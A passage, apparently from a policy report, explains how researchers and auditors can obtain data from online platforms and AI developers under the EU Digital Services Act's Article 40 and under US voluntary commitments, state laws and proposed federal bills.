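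1. The researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. She describes her question, the data she needs and how she will protect it. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and promise to publish her results free of charge.
2. If the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base approves, it sends the platform a formal request.
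3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
4. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

The Commission added detailed rules in a delegated act of July 2025, which took effect that October. The coordinator chooses the form of access according to how sensitive the data is. A platform may be able to send less sensitive data to the researcher or provide it through an interface. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where the researcher analyses the data under controls on what she can take out. The platform can't restrict the researcher's choice of standard analysis software unless the coordinator's request allows it.

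This is the closest legal counterpart to flexible query access, because the researcher writes the question and the company doesn't have to anticipate it. But here a regulator approves the question, so the company can't reject it just because the answer may be embarrassing. Unlike a PySyft user, the researcher may work directly with the real data, so the coordinator has to vet her as well as her question.

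Burnat and Davidson, whose audit ended in December 2024, found that none of the four platforms they studied let researchers see how strongly its algorithm amplified posts. Researchers also couldn't get the posts moderators had removed or the reasons for their removal. They can now ask a coordinator for such data.

Article 40 also gives researchers a right to access data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers this access.

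Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers only some AI chatbots. A chatbot built into a designated platform can fall within the Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Act over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A researcher could therefore reasonably ask the Irish coordinator, which is responsible for X, for the data needed to count Grok's toxic replies on the platform last month. The investigation doesn't guarantee that she would get it, particularly if she wanted private conversations.

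The developer of a separate chatbot app has no duty under Article 40 unless the Commission designates the service. If enough people use a chatbot that searches the web, the Commission might designate it as a very large search engine. The article would be harder to apply to a model that companies use only through an API or that the developer runs only internally.

### Voluntary audits and proposed laws in the United States

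The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before those standards are settled.

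Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor can't use them to force a company to show its weights or logs. If a company refuses, the auditor has to rely on the contract or resign.

State law can also leave the form of access unspecified. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to hire an evaluator or to offer any particular form of access. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual independent audits and given auditors access to unredacted materials as necessary for their work. Auditors could have used this provision to demand internal documents, but the bill didn't specify whether they could query the usage log or run code on the model.

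Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request an advanced AI system's code, training data and weights, and would fine developers that didn't comply at least $1 million a day. The department could then run any test it liked on its own computers, but it would have to protect the weights from theft. The bill wouldn't give independent researchers any access of their own.
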